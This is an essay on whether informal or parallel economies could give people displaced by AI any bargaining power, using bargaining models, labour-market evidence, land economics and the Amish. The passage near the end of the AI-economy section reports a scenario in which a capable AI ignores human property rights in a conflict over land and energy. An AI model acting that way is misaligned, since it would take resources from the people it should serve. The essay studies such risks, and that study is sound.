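# Can informal parallel economies give people displaced by AI any bargaining power?

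## What bargaining power is and how an informal economy could supply it

An informal economy is work and trade that is legal in itself but that the state does not register, tax or protect. A large share of the world's workforce belongs to one, including street vendors, tailors who sew at home and day labourers who take cash. A parallel economy is a network in which people shut out of the main economy produce for and trade with each other, whether legally or not. Prisoners who sell one another haircuts and instant noodles run a parallel economy, as do refugees who keep stalls inside a camp. The two overlap but are not the same. A woman who sells lunches outside an office tower works informally, but her customers earn their wages in the main economy, and her trade would end if they left.

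If artificial intelligence (AI) came to do most of the work, many people could no longer earn a living from the main economy. They would still have skills and wants, so they could work for one another in an informal economy. That might keep them fed and housed. Whether it would also give them influence over governments or the owners of the AI is a separate question, because a group can have its needs met without having influence, or have influence while its needs go unmet. For example, a remote farming village may eat well but have no influence on the national government, while a hungry crowd blocking the capital's only bridge may quickly get a meeting with a minister.

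Influence here means bargaining power: the ability to get a better deal from another party because refusal would cost that party something.

### Fallbacks and the gain from cooperation

Economists describe a bargain with two quantities. The fallback, or outside option, is what each side has if they reach no agreement. The gain from cooperation is what the two sides produce together beyond the sum of their fallbacks. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing that gain, which he derived from four conditions: the two sides waste nothing, sides in identical positions get identical amounts, the units in which each side measures its payoff make no difference, and removing options the two sides would not have agreed on does not change the result. When the sides are dividing money and each cares only about the amount it gets, the rule with equal weights gives each side its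 fallback plus half the gain from cooperation.

Write S for what the two sides have if they agree, and f for a fallback. Then

workers' income = f(workers) + ½ × [S − f(workers) − f(owners)]

which simplifies to ½ × [S + f(workers) − f(owners)]. Workers do better when their own fallback rises, and they also do better when the owners' fallback drops.

Suppose owners and workers make 100 together. Without workers the owners could make 20, and without the owners' land and equipment the workers could make 10. The gain from cooperation is 70. If they split it equally, workers get 10 plus 35, or 45, and owners get the other 55. If a parallel economy then develops in which workers could make 30, the gain from cooperation falls to 50, and workers get 30 plus 25, or 55. Workers can get this larger share without leaving their jobs, as long as they could leave and the owners know it.

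| Situation | Total if they agree | Owners' fallback | Workers' fallback | Gain from cooperation | Owners get | Workers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners need workers | 100 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 55 | 45 |
| Workers also have a parallel economy | 100 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| Machines replace the workers | 130 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Machines replace the workers, who can disrupt | 130 | 80 | 25 | 25 | 92.5 | 37.5 |

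The third row shows full automation. Machines let the owners make 100 alone, and the workers still make 30 among themselves. The total is 130 whether or not the two sides cooperate, so the gain from cooperation is zero and the workers keep only their own 30.

Equal weights are a simplification. In real negotiations, the side that can wait longer often takes more than half of the gain, and versions of Nash's rule with unequal weights allow for this. Using unequal weights would change the figures in the first two rows of the table but not the third, where there is no gain to divide.

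A second qualification is that some later bargaining models separate what a side lives on during a dispute from what it could get by leaving for good. In those models, the option to leave matters only if it beats the deal already on offer. A parallel economy worth 30 would then do nothing for workers who already get 45, unless they could live off it during the dispute and return to their jobs afterwards. They could do that with a soup kitchen that feeds strikers, but probably not with a farm three hundred miles away.

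The table also shows that a better fallback can raise workers' welfare without giving them influence, which depends on what owners would lose if workers refused to deal with them. While owners still need workers, the parallel economy raises workers' income by 10, which comes out of the owners' share, so owners have a reason to care how good the workers' alternative is. Once machines do the work, members keep the whole gain from a better parallel economy. If they make 40 among themselves instead of 30, they are 10 better off. But the owners have 100 either way. They lose nothing if the workers refuse to deal with them, so they have no reason to offer anything.

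The same holds for governments, which bargain less openly. A government can grant aid, legal status or forbearance, which means deliberately not enforcing a law against people who break it to make a living. People who no longer work for the machines' owners may still have bargaining power with a government if they can threaten its votes, tax revenue or public order.

### Disruptive power

The fourth row of the table adds a threat. The workers have nothing to sell that the owners want, but they can block a road or port that the owners depend on. A blockade would cost the owners 20 and the workers 5. The fallbacks become 80 for the owners and 25 for the workers, because no agreement now means a blockade. The two sides together would have 25 more without the blockade, and half of that brings the workers to 37.5. That is 7.5 more than they had when they could only look after themselves, or half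 the difference between what the blockade would cost the owners and what it would cost the workers.

Disruptive power is this ability to harm others by stopping something they depend on. The best-known account of it is *Poor People's Movements* (1977), by Frances Fox Piven and the sociologist Richard Cloward. They were already arguing in 1963 that "the poor have few resources for regular political influence" and depend on boycotts, sit-ins, traffic tie-ups and rent strikes, according to Democracy Uprising's *Can Frances Fox Piven’s Theory of Disruptive Power Create the Next Occupy?* In the book, they tested the idea on four American movements: the unemployed workers and the industrial workers of the 1930s, the civil rights movement and the welfare rights movement. They concluded that the poor make their gains through mass defiance and get little from ordinary politics.

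People exercise bargaining power by withdrawing cooperation. In an interview with Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association, Piven gave the example of domestic workers. If they do not come to work, their employers may not be able to go to work either, and the disruption spreads through a chain of people who rely on one another. In a 2020 interview with Phenomenal World, Piven argued more broadly that schools, hospitals and housing all depend on people playing their part and following the rules, so nearly everyone has some cooperation to withdraw.

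That breadth matters for displaced people because they can no longer withhold their labour, the most familiar form of leverage. They can still withhold rent as tenants or block a road by sitting down in it. But the theory rests on interdependence, so a group has no power if the other side no longer depends on it for anything and the group cannot disrupt anything else the other side depends on.

Critics have disputed how much disruption explains. Dissent's *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, a 1980 response to the book, credits its historical richness but rejects the sharp choice between disrupting and organising. Many of the cities that spent the most on relief per head or made the highest monthly payments, such as Rochester and Racine, do not appear in Piven and Cloward's discussion of protest. The response also argues that third-party support for a protest's demands matters more than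 the protest's seriousness, and that formal organisation did bring industrial workers power. Both objections are consistent with the bargaining rule. Outside support gives a government more to lose, because refusing a popular demand may lose it votes as well as a day's traffic. An organisation makes a threat more credible because it can both start a blockade and end it.

In the worked example, the workers would have difficulty making their threat believable, because carrying it out would leave them with 25 when they could have had 30 by staying at home. Owners who think the workers won't accept that loss can ignore the threat, and owners who can clear the road cheaply can ignore it even if it is sincere.

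A parallel economy could help with influence indirectly, by reducing what workers lose when they cause disruption. If they had no food of their own during a blockade and lost 15 as a result, the threat would be worth only 2.5 to them. If shared kitchens and gardens cut that loss to 5, the threat would be worth 7.5. The pressure on the owners still comes from the blockade, but the parallel economy helps the workers sustain it.

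The owners can also threaten the workers. Suppose the owners, or a government acting for them, can wreck the parallel economy at a cost to themselves of 4. The owners' fallback is then 96 and the workers' is 0, and the rule gives the owners 113 and the workers 17. The workers are in effect paying 13 to be left alone. Stalls and workshops feed people, but they are in known places, and anyone with the power to close them can demand payment for leaving them open.

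### Where a parallel economy's income comes from

So far the 30 that workers can make among themselves has been a given. Most parallel economies take in something from the main one: customers' wages, aid, or remittances, the money that relatives send from elsewhere. Call this outside inflow F. People who receive it spend part of it with one another and the rest on goods from outside. If c is the share of income spent inside, total income Y is the inflow plus what members earn from each other:

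Y = F + cY, and therefore Y = F/(1 − c)

With an inflow of 60 and c at 0.4, the first recipients spend 24 with their neighbours, who spend 9.6 with theirs, and so on until total income reaches 100. Members spend 40 of that 100 inside and 60 outside, so the outflow equals the inflow.

If F halves to 30, income halves to 50. With the smaller inflow, income can return to 100 only if c rises to 0.7, so that members buy 70 worth of goods and services from each other, up from 40. They would have to make for themselves, at a quality they will accept, 30 worth of things that used to come from outside, and these are likely to be hard to make. A camp barber can cut more hair but cannot start producing cooking fuel or antibiotics.

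The formula describes demand. It assumes that people inside have the time, tools and materials to supply whatever members want to buy, and that prices stay constant. These assumptions are reasonable for a settlement full of idle people with a little cash coming in, but they fail near self-sufficiency. At c = 0.9 an inflow of 60 would support an income of 600, and as c approaches 1 that income would grow without limit, which is impossible. Long before that point, the land, tools and skills people have would limit how much they could produce. The argument for a no-AI zone depends on whether people with enough of these could go on producing much as they did before AI.

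Inflow can also make the workers' fallback depend on the people they are bargaining with. With c at 0.4, a fallback of 30 requires an inflow of 18. If that 18 comes from purchases by the households the workers are in dispute with, those households can stop buying, and the fallback drops towards what the workers can make without outside money. Mass displacement would also squeeze the inflow, since people who lose their wages stop being customers and may become vendors themselves.

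### What AI has done to jobs so far

AI systems can now complete a good part of some kinds of paid work from start to finish. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly freelance jobs from Upwork, ranging from architecture and animation to data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each did so on about 21%.

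The projects in the index cover less than a full job does. They exclude physical labour and work that involves dealing with people, and each comes with a written brief and all the necessary files. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

Employment figures show much less displacement than a sixteen-fold rise in one year might suggest. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of economy-wide displacement. However, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The summary of the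 revised paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, attributes the gap mainly to firms hiring fewer young people, with little sign of extra departures.

Researchers dispute how much of the gap AI caused. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation flawed when the reported gap was 16%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves describe the pattern as suggestive, not causal. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, which is evidence against the simplest rival explanation, a slump in the technology industry. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of it emerged before generative AI was widely used.

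French evidence is similar. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment at firms that reported heavy use of AI did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

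The evidence that AI is displacing workers is even weaker in Canada. A Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. A later study by the agency reached the conclusion in MoneySense's headline, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The Bank of Canada sees a higher risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations, due more to difficulty getting hired than to layoffs, but it says the rise began in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

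AI could raise or lower total employment, since it may replace some workers but may also make workers more productive and so raise the demand for labour. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that empirical studies cannot yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption of AI remains modest. Mass displacement by AI is still a supposition, as nobody has yet observed it in any of these countries. The case for taking it seriously rests on how fast AI is improving, since the job figures so far mainly show that some young people are finding it harder to get a first job.

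## Could people shut out of an automated economy trade among themselves?

In *In Praise of Job Destruction* (2026), the philosopher Michael Huemer rejects the worry that AI will enrich a handful of owners and leave everyone else to starve. He imagines that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, grow vastly wealthy from super-smart robots and share none of the wealth. Everyone else, he argues, could still work. Farmers who had lost their jobs to robots could go back to picking fruit by hand and trade it for clothes handmade by former textile workers. Huemer asks how Musk and Altman would stop people from trading with each other.

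Farms run by robots could take human farmers' customers only by selling food those customers can afford. Customers who can't afford it will go on buying from human farmers. Computer Weekly's *Want a 200% pay rise?* similarly argued in 2018 that people will either get to consume what robots make or carry on with the economy they already have.

Huemer goes further and would welcome AI replacing every job. He argues that if there were no demand for labour, human work could add nothing to production, so machines must already have satisfied every desire that labour used to serve. This does not follow from the essay's own definition of demand, which is based on what people can offer in exchange, not on what they want. Someone with nothing to offer still gets hungry, and no employer profits from feeding them. The argument about trade does not depend on this claim, since it requires only that people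 with unmet wants can meet some of them by working for one another.

### A theorem about a no-AI zone

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) proves a version of this idea for a model economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do every economically valuable kind of work with compute, or computing power. Replacing a person in any kind of work takes a certain amount of compute. Before AGI, that amount is infinite for work that computers cannot do. With AGI, it is finite for all work, including physical work, because computers can control machines. Compute is scarce at any given moment but grows without limit.

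Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that growth stalls without more of it. Restrepo's examples include producing food and energy. Other work, such as crafts and hospitality, can stay at a fixed level while the rest of the economy grows. Firms eventually automate all the bottlenecks. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = v × (Q + H)

where Q is the stock of compute, H is all human labour measured by the compute it would take to replace it, and v is what one unit of compute produces. People and computers no longer need each other, so their contributions simply add up. A worker therefore earns the value of the compute they save. If replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes 6 units of compute, and each unit could otherwise produce $5 of output, the nurse earns $30 an hour. People in work that firms leave to humans earn less than the cost of replacing them, because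 otherwise firms would automate that work too.

Wages stay above zero in this economy, but they stop growing with output. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^54 for all the world's computers in the long run. Ten billion brains could therefore perform up to 10^28, or about one part in 10^26 of the total, and labour's share of income would be about as small.

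A tiny share of a vast economy may still be more than people had before. Restrepo's Proposition 6 states that total wages are at least as high after AGI as they were before it. The proof imagines sending some workers to a no-AI zone, an area where people go on producing as they did before AI:

1. Competitive markets arrange production so that no rearrangement could raise total output.
2. Suppose a small fraction n of the workforce, with the same mix of skills as the whole, moves to the zone.
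3. Before AI, the whole workforce produced W₀ and received all of it as wages. With constant returns to scale, a hundredth of the workers produce a hundredth of the output, so the group in the zone produces n × W₀.
4. The rest of the economy loses what these workers were adding to it. In a competitive market that equals their pay, so the loss is n × W₁, where W₁ is total wages after AI.
5. The move cannot raise total output, so n × W₀ is no larger than n × W₁. Total wages after AI are therefore at least W₀.

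For example, suppose that before AI a thousand workers each produced 100. Ten move to the zone and produce 1,000 between them. If wages outside had dropped to 80, the main economy would lose only 800, and total output would rise by 200. But that would mean the economy was not arranging production efficiently before they moved, which contradicts the first step.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) uses similar reasoning in a different model, in which AI must raise total labour income because otherwise the firms that existed before AI could start up again and make a profit. Neither model includes landlords or other owners who collected part of the income before AI, so the second proof does little to show what happens when production needs land.

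The guarantee covers workers as a group. Suppose a surgeon earned 180 before AI and a cleaner 20, and afterwards each earns 110. Their total rises from 200 to 220, but the surgeon loses 70. The surgeon could not recover the old salary by moving to a no-AI zone, because that salary depended on cleaners working for 20, and cleaners who can earn 110 outside the zone have no reason to join.

The comparison also starts from an economy with no computers. In a *Discussion* of the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) say it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. If average wages were 100 without computers, 140 today and 120 under AGI, Proposition 6 would hold and workers would still be worse off than they are now. Restrepo's own account of the transition allows for such a drop. Total wages rise steadily when a shortage of compute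 sets the pace of automation, but wages can fall suddenly when new algorithms set the pace.

As long as the proof's assumptions hold, nobody needs to move to the zone. Competition between firms keeps wages up, whether or not anyone fears that workers will leave, and Restrepo expects that human workers would not be missed. But competition may fail. Thompson and colleagues warn that AI firms' shareholders could gain overwhelming political power, and workers might no longer receive what they add to output. Wages could then drop below what people can make among themselves, and some of them would use the zone as a fallback.

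### Who owns the land

Restrepo acknowledges that the proof assumes compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production needs anything else that is finite, as Huemer's fruit pickers need an orchard, the third step fails because the zone has to compete with the AI economy for it. Restrepo replies that AI may increase the supply of land and energy. Even if it does not, the combined income from wages and land would still rise, because a group that took its share of the land into the zone could produce what it did before. Restrepo writes that people cannot be collectively worse off, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor".

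That "we" includes landlords and tenants. A hypothetical family grows 3 units of food a year on one hectare and needs 1 to survive. AI firms want the same hectare for data centres or solar panels, and their bids set the rent. The table shows the family's yearly income in units of food, assuming nobody will pay for its labour elsewhere.

| Yearly rent | Tenants who farm | Owners who farm | Owners who let the land |
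|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | Cannot pay the rent | 3 | 5 |

Once the rent passes 2, tenants fall below subsistence. At 2.5, the hectare is still worth more as a farm than as a site for solar panels, but the tenants keep only half of what they need. Owners can eat the whole harvest, and when the rent reaches 5, they do better by renting out the land and buying food. Labour and land together bring in 3 at the lower rents and 5 at the highest, so Restrepo's second reply is correct, but the tenants get none of the increase.

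In the centuries before industrialisation, land was scarce and labour dispensable, according to Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). Population grew until an extra worker produced just enough to live on, and land was worth far more relative to other things than it is today. AI systems could have the same effect as population growth if they add workers without adding land.

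However, rents will not necessarily rise. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, notes that only a small share of output currently pays for natural resources, so their scarcity should matter little while conditions stay close to today's. This is fair for the economy as a whole, but many poor families spend most of their budgets on rent and food.

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) works out when automation would raise land rents. In this model, rents rise only if people spend less in total on automated goods. Suppose an economy has 100 units of basic resources, and people always spend as much on land as on the things AI does not make. If spending on automated goods drops from 60 to 20, spending on land doubles from 40 to 80. If people instead buy so much more at low prices that spending on automated goods rises to 80, spending on land falls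 to 20. Song used AI for much of the algebra and says the proofs still need a final manual check, but this result is simple enough to confirm by hand. The model's main limitation is that only consumers compete for land. Data centres that outbid farmers could push rents up even if consumers spent less on land.

Tools raise the same problem as land. Trammell shows that wages can fall even when natural resources are plentiful, if capital moves away from uses that help human workers. Suppose machines can produce on their own, people can produce with tools, and owners put their capital wherever it earns more. In one version of the model, a unit of capital working alone earns 0.25, a worker has 4 units of tools, and the wage is 1. If machines become ten times as productive, owners withdraw tools until the worker has only 0.04 units and earns 0.1. But if the worker owned those 4 units, their total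 income would rise from 2 to about 10, nearly all of it from renting them out. The blog post *wages under superintelligence* similarly concludes that people priced out of the market for capital could earn only what they can with their bare hands.

Owning land helps only if people can afford to keep it. If the rent is 5 and buyers pay twenty years' rent for land, the family's hectare is worth 100. A property tax of 2% takes 2 of the 3 units of food they grow, leaving just enough to live on. If the rent rose to 8, the tax would be 3.2, more than the harvest. The family would have to rent out the hectare, which would bring in 4.8 after tax. They would be better off than when they farmed, but if their neighbours did the same, there would be no farming community left to trade with.

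Owners also need governments to respect their title and need their land to stay usable. One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's repost of *In Praise of Job Destruction* objects that the richest 1% of the world, about 80 million people, could harm everyone else without interfering with their trade. The reader's example is private jets, of which there are about 25,000 today. If each of the 80 million had one, the pollution would reach people who had never dealt with them.

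An Econlib (2011) post summarized the hopeful view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Thomas Malthus expected population growth to hold wages at subsistence, while the economist Julian Simon thought that growing populations would become richer. On this view, robots would have to live on their wages, but people would live well from the land, capital and robots they own. That is plausible for people with property. A displaced office worker who rents a flat and has no land to farm or let would depend on wages, as the robots would, but would also need food.

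### Wages below subsistence and a shrinking human share

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts odds on that outcome: roughly 1 in 3 that human wages will crash below subsistence within 20 years, and 2 in 3 within 100. The underlying model has three inputs, labour L, capital K and land T:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × T¹⁻ᵃ⁻ᵇ

Here A is the level of technology, and AI systems count as labour because they can do anything a worker can. Investment can add AI systems and capital but not land. As AI systems multiply, each worker, human or artificial, has less land to work with and adds less to output. If land's exponent is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital cuts wages in half if A stays the same, and A would have to double to prevent the fall.

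In an economy of humans only, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people would starve and the labour supply would shrink. With AI systems, wages can stay below that level, because they need only energy to run, and possibly less of it than a person. Barnett also argues that comparative advantage does not guarantee people a living, contrary to a common reply. Even if people always have some task at which they are relatively least bad, and both sides gain from trade, a person's gain may be too small to buy food.

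*what about the horses* objects that wages have risen over the long run even though the number of workers has grown enormously, because technology and capital grew faster. Barnett accepts that this could continue for many years after AGI arrives but doubts that it can last indefinitely. Even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That is a good reason to expect technology to reach a limit eventually, but it has little bearing on the next 20 years. The equation contains no dates, so the 1 in 3 figure depends on Barnett's judgement about how quickly AI systems will multiply compared with factories, railways and new inventions.

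The forecast is about wages, and Barnett stresses that people could still be well off if it comes true, because they might live on investments, government payments or charity. A no-AI zone would not help people who have none of these. Its members would pay the same price for land as everyone else, and if land is too expensive for them to live on their wages, it is also too expensive for them to rent and farm.

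Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe a scenario in which AI systems control their own earnings and accumulate capital alongside humans. As long as the AI respects human property rights, the result is a dual economy, with a relatively stagnant human part and a booming AI part that increasingly supplies itself. Inequality among humans may even decline. Growiec and colleagues also note that a country's inequality is the same whether foreigners or AI systems take the gains, and much the same applies if a few humans own the fast-growing part.

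If an economy splits into a human part and an AI part, the human share can shrink even as people grow richer. Suppose the human part starts at 90 and grows by 2% a year, while the AI part starts at 10 and grows by 20%. After 30 years, the human part is 163 and the AI part is about 2,370. People have 81% more than they started with, but their share of the total has dropped from 90% to 6%. If taxes and investment follow output, governments will have less and less reason to worry about the human part. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) examines this loss of influence.

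A smaller share could also put the property at risk. Growiec and colleagues warn that two economies on one planet may come into conflict over energy, land and minerals, and that a sufficiently capable AI could then ignore human property rights. They give no probability for this. In the land example, the family's hectare yields 3 units of food whatever happens outside, but its value to everyone else keeps rising, so others could gain more by taking it.

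### Small markets, shared networks and cheap goods

Even with enough land, people who trade only among themselves may produce less than they did before. Adam Smith argued that the size of a market limits how far people can specialise. A village of a hundred, for example, has too few patients to keep a heart surgeon busy. Restrepo's proof rules this problem out by assuming constant returns, under which ten people produce as much per head as ten million. The proof also holds only if the group in the zone is small, so that what the economy loses equals their wages. But people in the zone would want a large group, because it would be more likely to include specialists such as spectacle makers.

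Trammell considers the gains from specialisation weak, because opening trade between similar countries does not raise output much in either. But that evidence comes from whole countries, and small losses add up as a market keeps shrinking. Suppose that each time a market halves, output per head falls by 5%. Going from a country of 330 million people to an isolated settlement of 10,000 takes about fifteen halvings, so the settlement would lose about half its output per head. The loss would be much smaller if AI displaced a hundred million people at once and they could all trade with one another, so the first people to leave would have the hardest time.

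People who leave would also depend on suppliers and networks that serve everyone. A farmer today uses diesel, fertiliser, spare parts, roads, a phone and a bank account, and many of the firms that provide these would have little reason to serve customers with almost no money. Once manufacturers build only driverless tractors, parts for the old ones will run out. Networks are also expensive to run for a few people. If a water system costs 1,000 a year to maintain, each household pays 1 when a thousand share it and 10 when only a hundred do. The network's owner can also threaten to cut households off, which weakens their position in any dispute.

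Cheap goods from outside can also undercut producers in the zone, but only if people there have money from outside to buy them. A tailor who takes a day to sew a shirt cannot compete with a robot that makes one for pennies. If no outside money comes in, though, people import nothing and the tailor keeps every customer. Huemer's argument works best in this situation, but people are also poorest in it, because they must do without anything they cannot make.

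Suppose instead that money comes in, as in the earlier example where an inflow of 60 supported a total income of 100 and members spent 40 of it on one another's work. A government then raises its aid, bringing the inflow to 90. Members buy more of the cheap outside goods and spend only 10% of their income on one another. Their total income is still 100, but internal trade has shrunk from 40 to 10. They are better off because they can buy 50% more from outside and need to do only a quarter as much work for each other.

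They are also more dependent on the aid. If it stops after ten years, the tailor may have sold the sewing machine, and rebuilding the old trade will take time. The aid has made them better off but left them with less to fall back on if it ends. To preserve that fallback, members would have to agree to keep buying from one another even when outside goods were cheaper, and each would be tempted to break the agreement.

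### The Old Order Amish

People who think a separate economy could work often point to the Old Order Amish, a Christian group, nearly all in the United States, who avoid owning cars or using mains electricity and do much of their farming with horses. Together with related Amish groups, they number about 400,000. Someone replying to *wages under superintelligence* points out that the Amish live much better than the post's bare-handed workers, who live on five potatoes a day, and asks why other people could not leave an AI economy too.

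The Amish show that a community can refuse much of modern technology and still prosper. Their churches also partly protect local producers from cheap outside goods. A rule against owning cars keeps buggy and harness makers in business, and members who break it risk exclusion. Displaced people would have no such enforced rules at first, and most would not have chosen to live apart.

But the Amish also trade with outsiders, selling milk, vegetables, furniture and building work and buying steel, cloth and hospital treatment. They buy their land at market prices, often with money earned from outsiders. Around Lancaster, Pennsylvania, large families and expensive farmland have pushed many Amish men into carpentry, construction and small workshops, and some families have moved to states where land is cheaper. So far they have had to outbid only other farmers and property developers for land. AI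 firms might pay far more, and if AI put their furniture customers out of work, the Amish would have less money to bid with.

The Amish have also won legal exemptions. In 1961 the US tax authority seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer who refused on religious grounds to pay Social Security tax, which caused a public outcry. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed members of long-established religious groups that look after their own dependants from the tax. The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that Amish employers still had to pay it for their workers, but in 1988 Congress exempted employers whose workers share their faith. The Court also allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972).

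The Amish won these concessions without any economic power over the government. Refusing to obey gave them some leverage, because officials looked bad when they took a farmer's horses or prosecuted parents. It also helped that the concessions cost the government little money, since members who stop paying Social Security tax also give up the benefits, and the Amish still pay income and property taxes.

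Displaced workers could not count on the same treatment. *Yoder* rested on freedom of religion, and the Court added that a merely philosophical rejection of modern society, like Henry David Thoreau's, would not have been enough. Many displaced people would also have to ask to be given land, whereas the Amish wanted the government to leave them alone on land they had already bought.

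## The informal economy today: size, earnings and dependence on formal firms

The Amish and related groups number about 400,000, while the informal economy employs about 2.1 billion people. The second figure is a 2026 estimate by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, reported in *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (Lennon, 2026). Many of these workers never had a formal job to lose, but their work shows what people can earn when they can't get formal jobs, and how much of that income still comes from the formal economy.

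### How many people work informally

Informal employment made up 57.9% of all employment in 2025 and has barely changed since 2015, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth*. The regional figures below also draw on the ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook 2025* and on *Counting the World's Informal Workers* by WIEGO, a network that supports informal workers. The figure for the Arab States is the oldest and rests mainly on 2019 data.

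| Region | Informal share of employment | Source |
|---|---|---|
| World | 57.9% | UN Statistics Division |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Nearly 90% | Lennon |
| Asia and the Pacific | About 66% | ILO |
| South Asia alone | Nearly 87% | ILO |
| Arab States | 54% | WIEGO |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 51.1% | Lennon |
| Central and Western Asia | 31.5% | Lennon |
| Eastern Europe | 13.8% | Lennon |
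| Northern, Southern and Western Europe | 3.6% | Lennon |

The last figure looks low, since informal employment is 15.9% across all high-income countries in the ILO data that WIEGO reproduces. The share is higher in poorer countries. According to Macao News, the ILO's 2026 report puts it at 53% in upper-middle-income countries, 83.4% in lower-middle-income countries and 90.2% in low-income countries.

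About 47% of informal workers are own-account workers, who work for themselves and employ nobody. Another 35% are employees, 16% help in a family business, and fewer than 3% employ others. In low-income countries more than four in five informal workers work for themselves or their families, while in high-income countries 63% are employees.

These numbers come from surveys that ask people about their work. Our World in Data's *Share of workers in informal employment* (2026) counts a job as informal if it lacks basic social or legal protection and employment benefits, and excludes illegal activities. The series follows an older international definition of employment that includes people who grow food for their own use, so a family that eats its whole harvest and trades with nobody still adds to the number of informal workers.

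### How much they produce and earn

In developing economies, the informal sector accounts for more than 70% of employment but just under a third of gross domestic product (GDP), according to the World Bank's *Widespread Informality Likely to Slow Recovery from COVID-19 in Developing Economies* (2021), which announced the bank's study *The Long Shadow of Informality*. If 70% of workers produce a third of output, each produces on average about a fifth as much as a formal worker.

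That ratio is rough, because nobody observes informal output directly. Elgin, Kose and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Informality*, describe the two main ways of estimating it. One uses a model economy in which people divide their time between a taxed sector and an untaxed one. The other works as follows:

1. Researchers choose likely causes of informal activity, such as high taxes, and likely signs of it, such as heavy use of cash.
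2. A statistical model finds the hidden quantity that best connects the causes with the signs.
3. That quantity has no units, so the researchers scale it to match an earlier estimate of informal output in a base year.

The second method inherits any error in the earlier estimate. Its results also change with the choice of causes and countries, and its standard version uses GDP as both a cause and a sign of informal activity. The phrase "a third of GDP" also needs careful reading, because estimates compare informal output with official GDP, which already includes some informal activity. In a 2008 survey, national statistical agencies reported adjustments for unobserved activity ranging from 0.8% to 31.6%.

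The employment and output figures also cover different things. Output estimates leave out what households produce for themselves, so they omit the subsistence family's harvest even though the employment figures count the family as workers. In rich countries, however, the informal share of output is larger than the informal share of employment. *Key findings and policy messages*, a chapter of the World Bank study, puts the informal economy there at a fifth of GDP and 16% of employment. Much of that output may come from people with registered jobs and businesses, such as a plumber who declares some work and takes cash for the rest. This is a likelier explanation than informal workers being more productive than formal ones.

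Still, most of the gap in developing economies is probably real. Elgin and colleagues attribute it to lower skills, less equipment, poor access to loans and markets, and small scale. Some owners also keep their workshops small to avoid attracting tax inspectors. Another cause is that surveys count people as employed whether they work two hours a day or ten, and a street vendor may spend much of the day waiting for customers.

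Informal earnings also depend on how rich the surrounding economy is. Developing economies have 95% of the world's informal employment but only half of its informal output, according to the World Bank. The average informal worker in a rich country therefore accounts for about nineteen times as much output as one in a developing country. Some of that difference comes from the measurement problems above, and some from skills and tools. Customers' incomes matter as well. A barber in Zurich earns more than a barber in Dhaka for the same haircut because customers in Zurich have more to spend.

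Surveys measure earnings more directly. *The impact of robots in Latin America* (Brambilla, César and colleagues, 2023) reports average monthly earnings in 2004 for the cities of three countries, measured in 2011 dollars and adjusted for local prices. It defines informal employees as those who do not pay into a pension fund.

| Country | Formal employees | Self-employed | Informal employees |
|---|---|---|---|
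| Argentina | $941 | $669 | $482 |
| Brazil | $651 | $573 | $322 |
| Mexico | $871 | $581 | $516 |

Informal employees earned 50% to 60% as much as formal ones. The self-employed earned more, although that group includes professionals as well as vendors.

Formal workers tend to have more schooling and experience, so an informal worker who found a formal job would not necessarily double their pay. But the job would bring other advantages. *Informality*, a research review by Ulyssea, Bobba and colleagues (2025), cites an estimate that the average informal employee would give up 18.7% of their earnings to have the same job made formal. Nearly two-thirds of that value comes from greater stability and better prospects of finding other work, and the rest from the insurance that formal jobs provide.

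### Three explanations for the informal sector

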